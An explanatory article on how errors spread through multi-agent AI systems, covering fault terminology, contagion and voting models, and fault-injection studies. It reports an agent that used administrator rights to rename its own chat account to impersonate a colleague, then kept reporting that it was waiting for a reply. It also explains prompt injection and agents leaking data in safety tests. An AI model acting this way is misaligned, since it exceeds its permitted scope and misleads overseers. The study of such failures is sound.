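# How faults and errors spread through interacting AI components, people and attackers

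## Faults, errors and failures in systems with AI components

Error propagation occurs when an error passes from one part of a system to another, or from one moment of its operation to a later one. In AI systems, the parts can be trained models, databases, web services, ordinary programs and people, and an error can start in any of them. For instance, a company's refund system might combine a model that reads complaints, a program that looks up orders, a second model that drafts the refund and a clerk who approves it. If the program returns the wrong order, the second model will draft a refund for the wrong amount, and the customer will receive that amount unless the clerk notices.

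Decades before language models existed, engineers had a vocabulary for faults, errors and failures. It comes from dependable computing, the study of computer systems whose service people can justifiably trust. Two professional groups formed a joint committee on the field's basic terms in 1980. More than twenty years of revision led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose definitions cover both single logic gates and networks of computers with human operators. These definitions apply to AI with few changes.

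### The chain of fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "mistake" can mean a failure, an error or a fault. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from what it should be. An *error* is an incorrect state inside the system, whether or not anyone can see it yet. A *fault* is the cause of an error.

A billing program might contain a wrong line of code for leap years. This fault is dormant until 29 February, when the line runs and writes a wrong date into memory. The wrong date is an error. If the program prints it on an invoice, the program has failed. If nobody requests an invoice that day, the next calculation overwrites the date and no failure occurs. According to Avižienis and colleagues, many errors never cause a failure, either because the system has some redundancy (often unintended) or because it never uses the incorrect part of its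 state.

Suppose component B uses the output of component A. An error inside A causes further errors as A computes, and when one of them reaches the output, A has failed to deliver a correct result to B. This failure is an external fault for B, and it causes an error in B when B uses the output. B may then affect C in the same way. In the refund system, the lookup program's failure is an external fault for the drafting model, but the company as a whole has not failed yet because the wrong order number is still internal. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

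*Propagation* is the passing of an error from one component, or person, to another. *Amplification* is propagation in which the error grows in size, in the number of components it affects or in its consequences, as when a manager misreads a deadline and passes it to five teams. In *masking*, a later component absorbs the error, so it never reaches the output. Avižienis and colleagues use "masking" more narrowly, for redundancy that operates constantly, whether or not an error has been detected. They warn that it can hide a loss of redundancy. If one of three voting sensors fails, for example, the output stays correct and nobody learns that another failure could make it wrong. Practical designs therefore combine masking with error detection.

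They also distinguish failures that come with a warning from failures that do not. A crash or an error message signals the next component to stop. A fluent wrong answer from a language model looks the same as a right one, so the next component or person to read it has to detect the error by other means.

### Agents and how they connect

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act as well as answer. In each turn, the model receives its *context*, which holds the task and a record of what has happened so far, and outputs an action such as a web search or a file edit. The surrounding software, or *harness*, carries out the action and adds the result to the context. A wrong statement in the context remains there on later turns, so an error can propagate through time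 inside a single agent.

In a system with several agents, an *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among the others and combines their results. The *topology* is the pattern of which agents pass output to which others. In a chain, a false claim by the first agent reaches the end only if every agent in between passes it on. In a star, all output goes through a hub, so an error there can reach every agent, but a single check at the hub would cover all the traffic. In a full mesh, every agent receives output from every other, so an error has many paths to spread, but each agent also has more versions of a claim to compare. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects is stronger.

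A *trace* is the full record of an agent run, with its messages, actions and observations. Researchers who want to measure spread directly plant a *seed*, a single deliberate error, and follow its *coverage*, the share of agents that have adopted it at a given time. (The older engineering literature uses "coverage" for the effectiveness of a technique for tolerating faults, which is a different quantity.)

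The classical definitions also cover people, since they treat a user as another system that receives a service. A *human in the loop* is a person who supplies input to an automated process, or reviews or approves its steps. A reviewer can stop an error, miss it, or introduce a new one.

### Where errors enter

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use. They list developers and their tools as possible sources of faults during development, and users, administrators, outside service providers and intruders, among others, during use. Three entry points matter most for AI systems.

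- **Training.** Annotators label some photographs of wolves as dogs, and the finished model repeats the confusion.
- **Exchange with other systems at runtime.** A price service returns last month's figure, and a purchasing agent orders on the strength of it.
- **Human users.** A user types the wrong account number, and the agent pays it.

An error from training is present in every copy of the model before anyone uses it, and it may stay dormant until some input triggers it. Errors of the other two sorts enter during a particular run, so it is easier to tell from a trace when they occurred. An attacker can use any of the three to get into the system.

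### A run that went wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run that illustrates most of this section's terms. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that sets agents office tasks in a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy ("clone") the repository and start a server.

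The agent had logged in to the chat as an administrator. When it did not find Alex Turner there, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". A human employee would presumably have searched the staff directory instead. The agent then sent a different colleague its question, which was addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The log records 201 events over 22 minutes, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

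| What happened | Where it sits | Term | Would restoring the agent's memory undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent settles on renaming an account | The agent's planning | Fault | Yes, though the same model may settle on it again |
| An account carries a false name | The chat system's user records | Error | No |
| The question is with the wrong colleague | The chat system's messages | Error | No |
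| The context treats Alex Turner as having been asked | The agent's memory | Error | Yes |
| No repository, no running server | The result for the user | Failure | No, someone still has to do the task |

The first row involves a judgement, because Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and causes can always be traced further back. Wang and colleagues place the origin at the planning step, but one could also trace it to whoever gave a chat agent the administrator rights that the rename required. In the classical terms, those rights look like a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets some other fault do harm. The second answer may be more useful to someone repairing the system, since withdrawing a permission is easier than retraining a model.

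When the failure occurred is also open to argument. Wang and colleagues write a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the condition required at the end, *I* the set of conditions that must stay true, *A* the set of actions the agent may take and *B* its budget. A run completes the task if *G* holds in the final state. It completes the task *in compliance with policy* only if every action also belonged to *A* and the conditions in *I* held. Here *G* required a cloned repository and a running server, and *A* did not include changes to the user directory. The agent therefore left its permitted scope at the rename, many turns before the run ended unsuccessfully. Even if it had then found the repository and started the server, the run would not have complied with policy.

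In tests, agents often finish a task but break a rule while doing it. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, ran three agents through the same scenarios, which were modelled on real deployments. No agent was fully correct and fully safe in all of them, and agents often completed a task but looked at unnecessary data or disclosed information to the wrong recipients. A score based only on task completion would count these runs as successes.

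In the renamed-account run, two of the agent's observations showed evidence of the problem, and the agent acted on neither. Wang and colleagues found that this was the usual pattern in the failed runs they annotated. If an operator had noticed the problem and restored the agent to its state before the rename, the agent would have lost its false belief that Alex had the question. But a fault would have remained in the chat system, which would still have listed an "Alex Turner" who is not Alex Turner. The restored agent, with no memory of making that entry, could then have found it and mistaken it for the real one.

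Conventional software makes retries safe by giving each request a key, which lets the receiving server recognise a duplicate and ignore it. This can fail when an AI agent retries a request, because its model writes the request anew each time. If the wording or format changes, a key computed from the request may change too, and the server may then carry out the same action twice, such as a payment.

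### Intact records that are wrong

Computer systems have long used checksums to detect changes in stored data. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a record when writing it. Computing the number again later shows whether the record has changed. Other checks verify that a message came from the account listed as its sender.

None of these would have caught the false name. An account with the necessary rights made the change through the ordinary administration page, and the database stored exactly the characters it received, so every checksum would match. The record was wrong because the account did not belong to Alex Turner. Wang and colleagues make the general point that an intact item in an agent can still be wrong, since its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

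Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, and they intend "improper" to cover more than "unauthorised", so the classical concept can include changes in meaning. The usual checks test for corruption and permission, but not for meaning. Conventional software has the same gap, since a clerk can type a wrong address into a sound database, but agents keep much more of their working state in prose, as plans, notes and summaries that other agents read. If a summary changes "not checked" to "verified", every later copy can be exact and still mislead whoever reads it.

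Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact with its source, version, time of observation and degree of uncertainty, along with a list of the conclusions that depend on it, so that correcting the fact also invalidates those conclusions. This would help later components that check this information, but it cannot make an unreliable source reliable, and someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

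### Accident and attack

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the user's request, the operator's rules and a fetched web page all reach the model as text in the same context, and nothing in that arrangement guarantees that the model will treat the web page only as information. Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection as crossing the boundary between data, which informs a decision, and authority, which permits an effect. The injected text can arrive in a retrieved document, in a memory that persists between sessions, or through a tool.

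In the older vocabulary, an attack is a malicious external fault, and like most external faults it needs a vulnerability to succeed. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an attack can closely resemble a physical accident. Cosmic rays can disturb a computer's hardware, and a person with a hairdryer can heat the memory until it produces errors that let them bypass the software's security. Both are possible because the hardware lacks protection.

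Accidental errors and attacks can also spread through agents by the same route. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier's bank details on the supplier's website before paying an invoice. It will pay a closed account if the page is out of date, or an attacker if the attacker has edited the page. In both cases, the wrong details pass from the page into the agent's context and then into the payment, and comparing them with an independent record would stop the error. Honest and hostile people may also use the same channels at the same time. In the case studies of *Agents of Chaos*, each agent had an owner, but non-owners could also reach it by chat and email, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents over those channels.

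The outdated account number reached the agent by accident, whereas an attacker chooses the error, words it to get past a filter and puts it where the agent is likely to look. The attacker can also wait for a week when the usual approver is on holiday, and may word the error so that each agent that reads it passes it on.

Tests with random errors and tests with deliberate attacks measure different things, which limits how far the results of one can stand in for the other. If researchers plant random errors in a system and one in a hundred reaches the output, that is a reasonable first estimate for similar accidents. It doesn't set an upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because an attacker can try many versions and keep the one that works. Likewise, an attack that succeeds nine times in ten shows that an error can spread by that route, but not how often an accidental error would.

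## Mathematical models of how errors spread

Mathematical models of error spread differ mainly in what they assume happens after the first mistake. The run may fail at once, the mistake may make more mistakes likely, other agents may copy it, or a majority may outvote it. Each assumption leads to a different formula, and measurements on real agents can test some of them.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step independently goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of success is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a 5% error rate, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. If checks catch and repair 80% of the errors, the error rate falls to 1% per step and the chance of success rises to about 82%. Reaching 90% would require repairing roughly nine errors in ten.

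The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally risky, so it leaves out differences between tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% error rate per step, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. The average rate is 5.5%, for which the formula gives 32% success over 20 steps. The actual success rate is 47%, because 82% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones succeed. The agent also appears to become more reliable as it works. Its error rate falls from 5.5% on the first step to about 2% on the twenty-first, but only because most of the runs that haven't failed by then are easy tasks.

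The evaluation organisation METR rates agents by *time horizon*, the length of task they complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant *hazard*, a fixed chance of failing for each minute of human work the task requires. This is the chain formula in continuous time, and it makes the time horizon a half-life. It also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%. In METR's data, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, so success declined more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies.

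Later analysts fitted the more flexible curve exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), in which *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and declines if κ < 1. A four- to sixfold gap corresponds to κ between about 0.8 and 0.6, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites fits of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' hazards probably decline during a task. But as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues, these curves pool many tasks, so they cannot distinguish an agent whose hazard falls during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks like the one above. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these two explanations.

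*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, a hazard that accelerates during long runs. But its figures are hard to relate to the chain formula. It projects 42% success over eight steps from a per-step reliability of 61%, whereas the formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

In the chain formula, a run ends at the first error. A real agent usually carries on from a situation it would not have reached by acting correctly, and it may be worse at choosing the next step from there. Researchers study this problem in the theory of *imitation learning*, where a system learns from recordings of an expert, such as a driver's steering or a person's writing. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the system to predict the expert's next action from the current situation. Recordings of a careful driver only show the car in the middle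 of the lane, so they don't show the system how to get back if it drifts towards the verge.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much an imitation learner can lose through its errors, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a task has *H* steps, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, the learner gains nothing from its first error onward. The first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1), and the learner then loses *H* − *t* + 1 steps. Summed over all *t*, the expected loss is at most ε*H*², and never more than *H*.

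When ε is 1%, the learner loses about 2 steps of a 20-step task and about 7 of a 40-step task, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by 3.7. A learner that recovered immediately after every slip would lose 0.2 steps on the shorter task and 0.4 on the longer one.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this growth with the square of the length. If there are |*S*| possible situations and the learner has *N* demonstrations, some task exists on which its expected loss is at least proportional to |*S*|*H*²/*N*. This holds even if the learner can act for itself and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. In situations that never came up during training, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and the proof constructs a task in which guessing there leads to a large loss.

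A learner can do better if it knows how actions change the situation. For such a learner and a *deterministic* expert (one that always acts the same way in the same situation), Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose loss grows no faster than *H* to the power 1.5. Worst-case examples can also mislead. Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example meant to be hard, but behaviour cloning learns it perfectly from a single demonstration.

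Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, identified conditions that remove the quadratic growth. For a deterministic expert, these are as follows:

- The training uses *log loss*, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train this way.
- The set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner can represent includes the expert's.
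- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, instead of learning a separate rule for each.
- The total reward for the task stays within a fixed range, however many steps it has.

Under these conditions, the bound on the loss doesn't depend on *H*. If the reward instead grows with the number of steps, the bound grows in proportion to *H*. If the steps also don't share parameters, the bound can grow with the square of *H*, because a learner with a separate rule for each step has up to *H* times as much to learn. Foster and colleagues cite the work of Ross and Bagnell and of Rajaraman and colleagues as examples of this last case, so the results are compatible.

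However, if the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same situation, as human writers do, the quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are *recoverable*. Recoverability measures how much one wrong action would worsen the outcome if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A wrong draft of a refund is easy to correct, but a refund sent to the wrong account may not be.

Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As they lengthened the tasks, the loss stayed flat for the robot and improved slightly in the game. In simplified text-generation experiments, the loss was largely independent of length, though they call those results more nuanced.

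Errors can grow much worse in physical control, where actions are often continuous quantities such as a steering angle. A learner can match a discrete choice exactly, but it always gets a continuous one slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with such actions, the error in operation can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For instance, if every step enlarged a deviation by 10%, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

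This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from its data. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates faithfully will be wrong for one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signals or random ones gave larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

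The theorem covers learners that respond smoothly and predictably to the current state. A learner can avoid the exponential growth by committing to several actions at a time, using a policy with more complex randomness, or training on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, demonstrations alone are not enough for any method. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the growth is at most polynomial for text and other discrete actions. The result is therefore more relevant to robots than to agents that fill in forms.

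These theorems describe how vulnerable a system's training leaves it to its own mistakes. They do not predict how often a particular agent will fail, and they model only a single learner.

### Contagion between agents

When there are several agents, they can also copy the error from one another. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim much like an epidemic. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, and *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted it at round *t*. The coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. The model then has four steps.

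1. Set *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Together these numbers form a matrix *A* that describes the topology.
2. Let β be the probability that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. Agent *j* has adopted it with probability *s*ⱼ(*t*), so the chance that *i* picks it up from *j* is β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*).
3. Assume that the sources act independently. Agent *i* then escapes all of them with probability ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*)), and it picks up the claim from at least one with probability *f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*)).
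4. Let δ be the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source.

An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already had it and kept it, or if it lacked it and picked it up:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*)

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. The best fit for a full mesh was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025.

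If one of the five agents starts with the codeword, coverage starts at 20%. After one round, that agent still has it with probability 0.975, and each of the others has it with probability 0.37, so coverage is (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or about 49%. In the next round, each of those four agents can get the codeword from the original agent or from the other three. An agent that lacks it fails to get it from any of them with probability (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³, or about 0.41, so it gets the codeword with probability of about 0.59. Its overall probability of having the codeword is therefore 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.59, or about 0.73, and coverage rises to about 78%.

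The predicted spread depends on each agent's starting probability. When fitting the model, Xie and colleagues gave every agent the same initial probability, equal to the coverage they observed after the first round. If all five agents start at 20% instead of one at 100%, the same β and δ give coverage of 41% and then 68%. Spread is slower because some transmission goes to agents that already have the codeword.

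#### The threshold

To predict whether a small error will grow, Xie and colleagues simplify the equation for the early rounds. While few agents have adopted the claim, 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is close to 1, and an agent rarely picks up the claim from two sources at once. The probability *f*ᵢ(*t*) is then roughly β times the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*) over all *j*, which gives

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*)**s**(*t*)

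Here **s**(*t*) lists the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, so multiplying the list by *I* leaves it unchanged. Over many rounds, the growth from repeatedly multiplying by *A* depends on its *spectral radius*, ρ(*A*), the size of its largest eigenvalue. Each round multiplies the error by about (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*), so the error grows if βρ(*A*) > δ. Xie and colleagues also write this condition as a ratio, *R* = βρ(*A*)/δ > 1.

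In a five-agent mesh, each agent reads four others, so ρ(*A*) = 4 and the growth factor is 0.975 + 1.48 = 2.455. This factor reproduces the rise from 20% to 49%, but it predicts an impossible 121% coverage in the next round, so the simplified form is useful only at the very beginning.

The table compares the four topologies that Xie and colleagues fitted. The values of ρ(*A*) follow from the links they describe.

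| Topology (five agents) | ρ(*A*) | β | δ | βρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with two-way links | 2 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0, or at least 1 if any return link exists | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0, or at least 0.85 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.370 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The one-way chain fails the growth condition, yet the codeword reached almost every agent. In the appendix, Xie and colleagues link each agent in this chain only to the next. Multiplying by *A* moves an error one place along, and after five multiplications nothing is left, so ρ(*A*) is zero. The threshold describes what happens if an error can keep circulating. An error can't circulate in this chain, but it needs only four moves to reach everyone. With β = 0.92 and no recovery, an error that starts in the first agent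 would reach an expected 94% of the chain in four rounds. A pipeline can therefore be below the threshold and still pass the error to its last agent nearly every time.

The condition has the opposite problem in topologies with loops, where it is almost always met. In the fitted mesh, βρ(*A*) is 1.48, and the recovery probability δ cannot exceed 1, so no amount of recovery would bring the mesh below the threshold. At the fitted δ, the transmission probability β would have to drop from 0.37 to below about 0.006 to do so.

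Xie and colleagues filtered the messages between agents in a mesh, and the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05 while final coverage fell from 76% to between 8% and 17%. The fitted δ was zero, so the system was still above the threshold, and a designer who looked only at the threshold would have missed the improvement. The filter evidently helped by slowing the error so much that it did not reach most agents before the run ended.

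The ratio *R* adds little because the fitted δ is close to zero. *R* is about 59 for the mesh, and calculating it for the star requires dividing by zero. A tiny change in δ can also change *R* greatly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the inequality in such cases. But when δ is exactly zero, whether the inequality holds depends only on whether the topology contains a loop.

δ may be low partly because the codeword has no meaning, so the agents have no grounds to reject it, and partly because five rounds leave little time to observe recovery. Agents may not be much better at rejecting meaningful errors, since a plausible but outdated notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested.

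The close fit of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four values of coverage. On records of real attacks, the mean squared error was 0.029, which is a typical error of about 17 percentage points in coverage. β also varied from 0.37 to 0.92 across the topologies, although it is supposed to describe only the agents, while *A* describes the links. An engineer therefore could not safely use a β measured in a chain to predict coverage in a mesh.

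### Votes and parallel subtasks

Extra agents can also remove errors. If a system puts the same question to several agents and takes the majority answer, an occasional wrong answer is outvoted. If the agents make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Agents that share a model, training data or a source tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.

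One can work out how much less from the variance of the average vote. Let there be *N* agents, each vote have variance *v*, and any two votes have correlation ρ (a different quantity from the spectral radius). The variance of the sum contains *N* terms equal to *v* and *N*(*N* − 1) terms equal to ρ*v*. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

*v*(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*

For independent votes it would be *v*/*N*. The *effective number* of voters is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as this one:

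*N*_eff = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent agents, and adding more can't raise the total above 2. In general, the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to language models acting as judges, cautions that the limit depends on the judges' errors being interchangeable and may not hold for other patterns of correlation.

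Discussion between agents can raise the correlation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) assumes that each round of debate removes a fraction α of the remaining disagreement. After τ rounds the correlation is 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^τ, where ρ₀ is its value before the debate. If agents start with a correlation of 0.3 and each round removes half of their disagreement, two rounds raise the correlation to 0.825 and lower the limit on effective voters from 3.3 to 1.2. In one of the paper's tests, the answers of 30 debating agents were no more diverse than those of a single agent.

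The effective number measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that a majority's accuracy depends on how the votes come to be correlated. For example, two large panels can both have members who are each right on 83% of questions, with a correlation of about 0.31 between members. The formula then gives each panel an effective number of roughly three voters.

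- In one panel, each member is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions. One question in ten is a trap, on which each member is right only 20% of the time. The majority gets nearly every trap question wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%.
- In the other, every member gets 60% of the questions right. On the remaining 40%, each has a 57% chance of being right, so a large enough majority is right almost every time.

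*Odds Law* proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which the members' shared circumstances give each of them less than a 50% chance of being right. Predicting how well voting will work therefore requires knowing how often these cases occur, which an average correlation doesn't show.

Requiring unanimous approval offers less protection when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each approve 20% of bad documents, all three will approve 0.8% of them if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always agree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that the correlation can be higher for bad cases than for good ones, so unanimous approval may reflect a blind spot the reviewers share.

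Assuming that errors are independent can make a vote look more reliable than it is, but it can make a chain, in which every step has to be right, look less reliable than it is. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, errors clustered in the hard runs, so more runs succeeded than independence would predict.

Many systems split a task among agents instead of having them all answer the same question. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives an upper bound on how often such systems fail. If *n* agents each do one subtask, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any error spoils the combined result, the result fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is at most *np*, which is *n* times the probability of an error in one subtask. If a central reviewer detects a share *d* of the errors, the bound falls to *n*(1 − *d*)*p*.

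In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software release, each with a 10% error rate. The release fails 27.1% of the time, or 14.3% if a reviewer catches half of the errors. These exact figures depend on Banu's assumption that errors are independent, but the *n*-fold limit also holds for correlated errors, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

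The bound compares the whole team with one agent doing one subtask, so it does not show that dividing a task makes it riskier. A single agent that did all three subtasks with the same error rate would also fail 27.1% of the time. Measured ratios are not estimates of *n* either. Banu discusses an empirical study by Kim and colleagues, who reported that errors rose by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with a central coordinator. Most of their systems had three agents, so 17.2 would exceed the bound if it measured the same thing. Banu explains that their figure compares overall error rates across varied tasks and designs, and that it supports the model only in the general sense that the systems with a coordinator did better.

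### Predicting spread from local measurements

The contagion model gives every link the same β and treats adoption as all or nothing. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a method that measures each agent's response separately and combines the measurements to predict what the whole system will do.

The measurements come from running a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output have changed on four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. A regression on many such pairs of runs then estimates, for each agent, how changes in the messages it receives combine into a change in its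 input, and how a change in its input affects its output.

The prediction multiplies these responses along each path through the workflow and adds the paths together. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one kind of error and that agent A sends its output to B and C. B's output changes by half as much as A's. C's output changes by 0.8 times as much as B's, plus 0.2 times as much as A's. A change of 1 in A's output then produces a change of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6 in C's. In matrix form, the predicted change in the final output is

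**ŷ** = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*^*L*)*MB***z**

where **z** is the change that the planted error makes at its source, *B* describes where it enters, *M* contains the agents' responses, *W* carries changes from one agent to the next, and *C* selects the final output. *L* is the number of links in the longest path. REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate point in the workflow, even if the same agent runs several times, so a feedback loop becomes a finite path. It therefore has no need for a threshold, and a one-way chain poses no special difficulty.

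Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on three models from the Qwen family and six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh. The questions came from the HotpotQA dataset and require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output responded to the planted error, then compared this ranking with REPA's using rank correlation, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. REPA scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 on the three models, an average of 0.84. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and leaves out the agents in between, scored 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36, an average of 0.47.

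REPA predicted the size of the response only slightly better than direct regression, with a mean absolute error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten sets of questions on different subjects, its rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and its mean absolute error from 0.02 to 0.49. It can help a designer judge which of two workflows is more sensitive to errors, but not how large the effect will be.

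In the experiments, the effect of an error also depended on where it entered. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The voting models suggest such a difference, since an error in a shared input misleads many agents at once.

A related diagnostic compares how much each agent has deteriorated with how much of that deterioration its sources would explain. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, the diagnostic identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. In a separate test, they disabled agents and then restored the instructions of the one the diagnostic selected. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32.

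REPA's main weakness is that it predicts how much an answer changes, as judged by a language model, rather than the probability that the answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues checked this observer model against two other language models and found reasonable agreement on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and less on hallucinations (0.60). However, they say this check does not validate the earlier scoring procedure used for the predictions. They compared REPA only with simpler regressions on the same data, not with other published methods such as the contagion model. Each set of estimates applies to one model in one workflow, so a developer who switches to a new model would have to measure again. Yu and colleagues use about 100 measurements per agent to get stable values.

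## Experiments that plant errors in a running system

In *fault injection*, researchers plant a known error in a working system, hold everything else fixed and measure how the output changes. They know where the error started and what the correct value was, so they don't have to work backwards from a failure to its cause. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so researchers repeat the runs and compare averages.

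Fault injection measures what happens once an error is in the system, but not how often errors arise on their own. If a false instruction spoils every run it enters, for example, it could cause failures in one run in ten thousand or one in ten, depending on how often such instructions appear. That frequency has to come from records of ordinary use.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. A model tends to make mistakes on difficult questions, which a second model checking the answer is likely to find difficult too. The checker is more likely to catch a mistake that a researcher plants in the answer to an easy question.

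### Repairing one component at a time

An early experiment on machine-learning systems planted corrections instead of errors. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captions photographs using three components in sequence. A visual detector lists what it recognises in the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model turns the listed words into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker compares these captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

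Paid online workers judged only 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photographs satisfactory. It was often hard to tell which component had caused a bad caption. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender", though with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

To separate these contributions, the researchers had workers correct one component's output at a time, then fed the corrected version to the rest of the system. For the detector, workers added or removed words. For the language model, they marked captions that were badly worded or described unlikely situations, and the researchers removed them. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. The system improved by 18% when the detector's output was corrected, 3% when the language model's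 was and 27% when the reranker's was. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

Fixing one component did not always help the whole system. The detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture with a teddy bear and glasses, but when workers removed that word, the caption became worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues warn that designers may tune a component to compensate for errors earlier in the pipeline, and that it can then fail when its input is correct.

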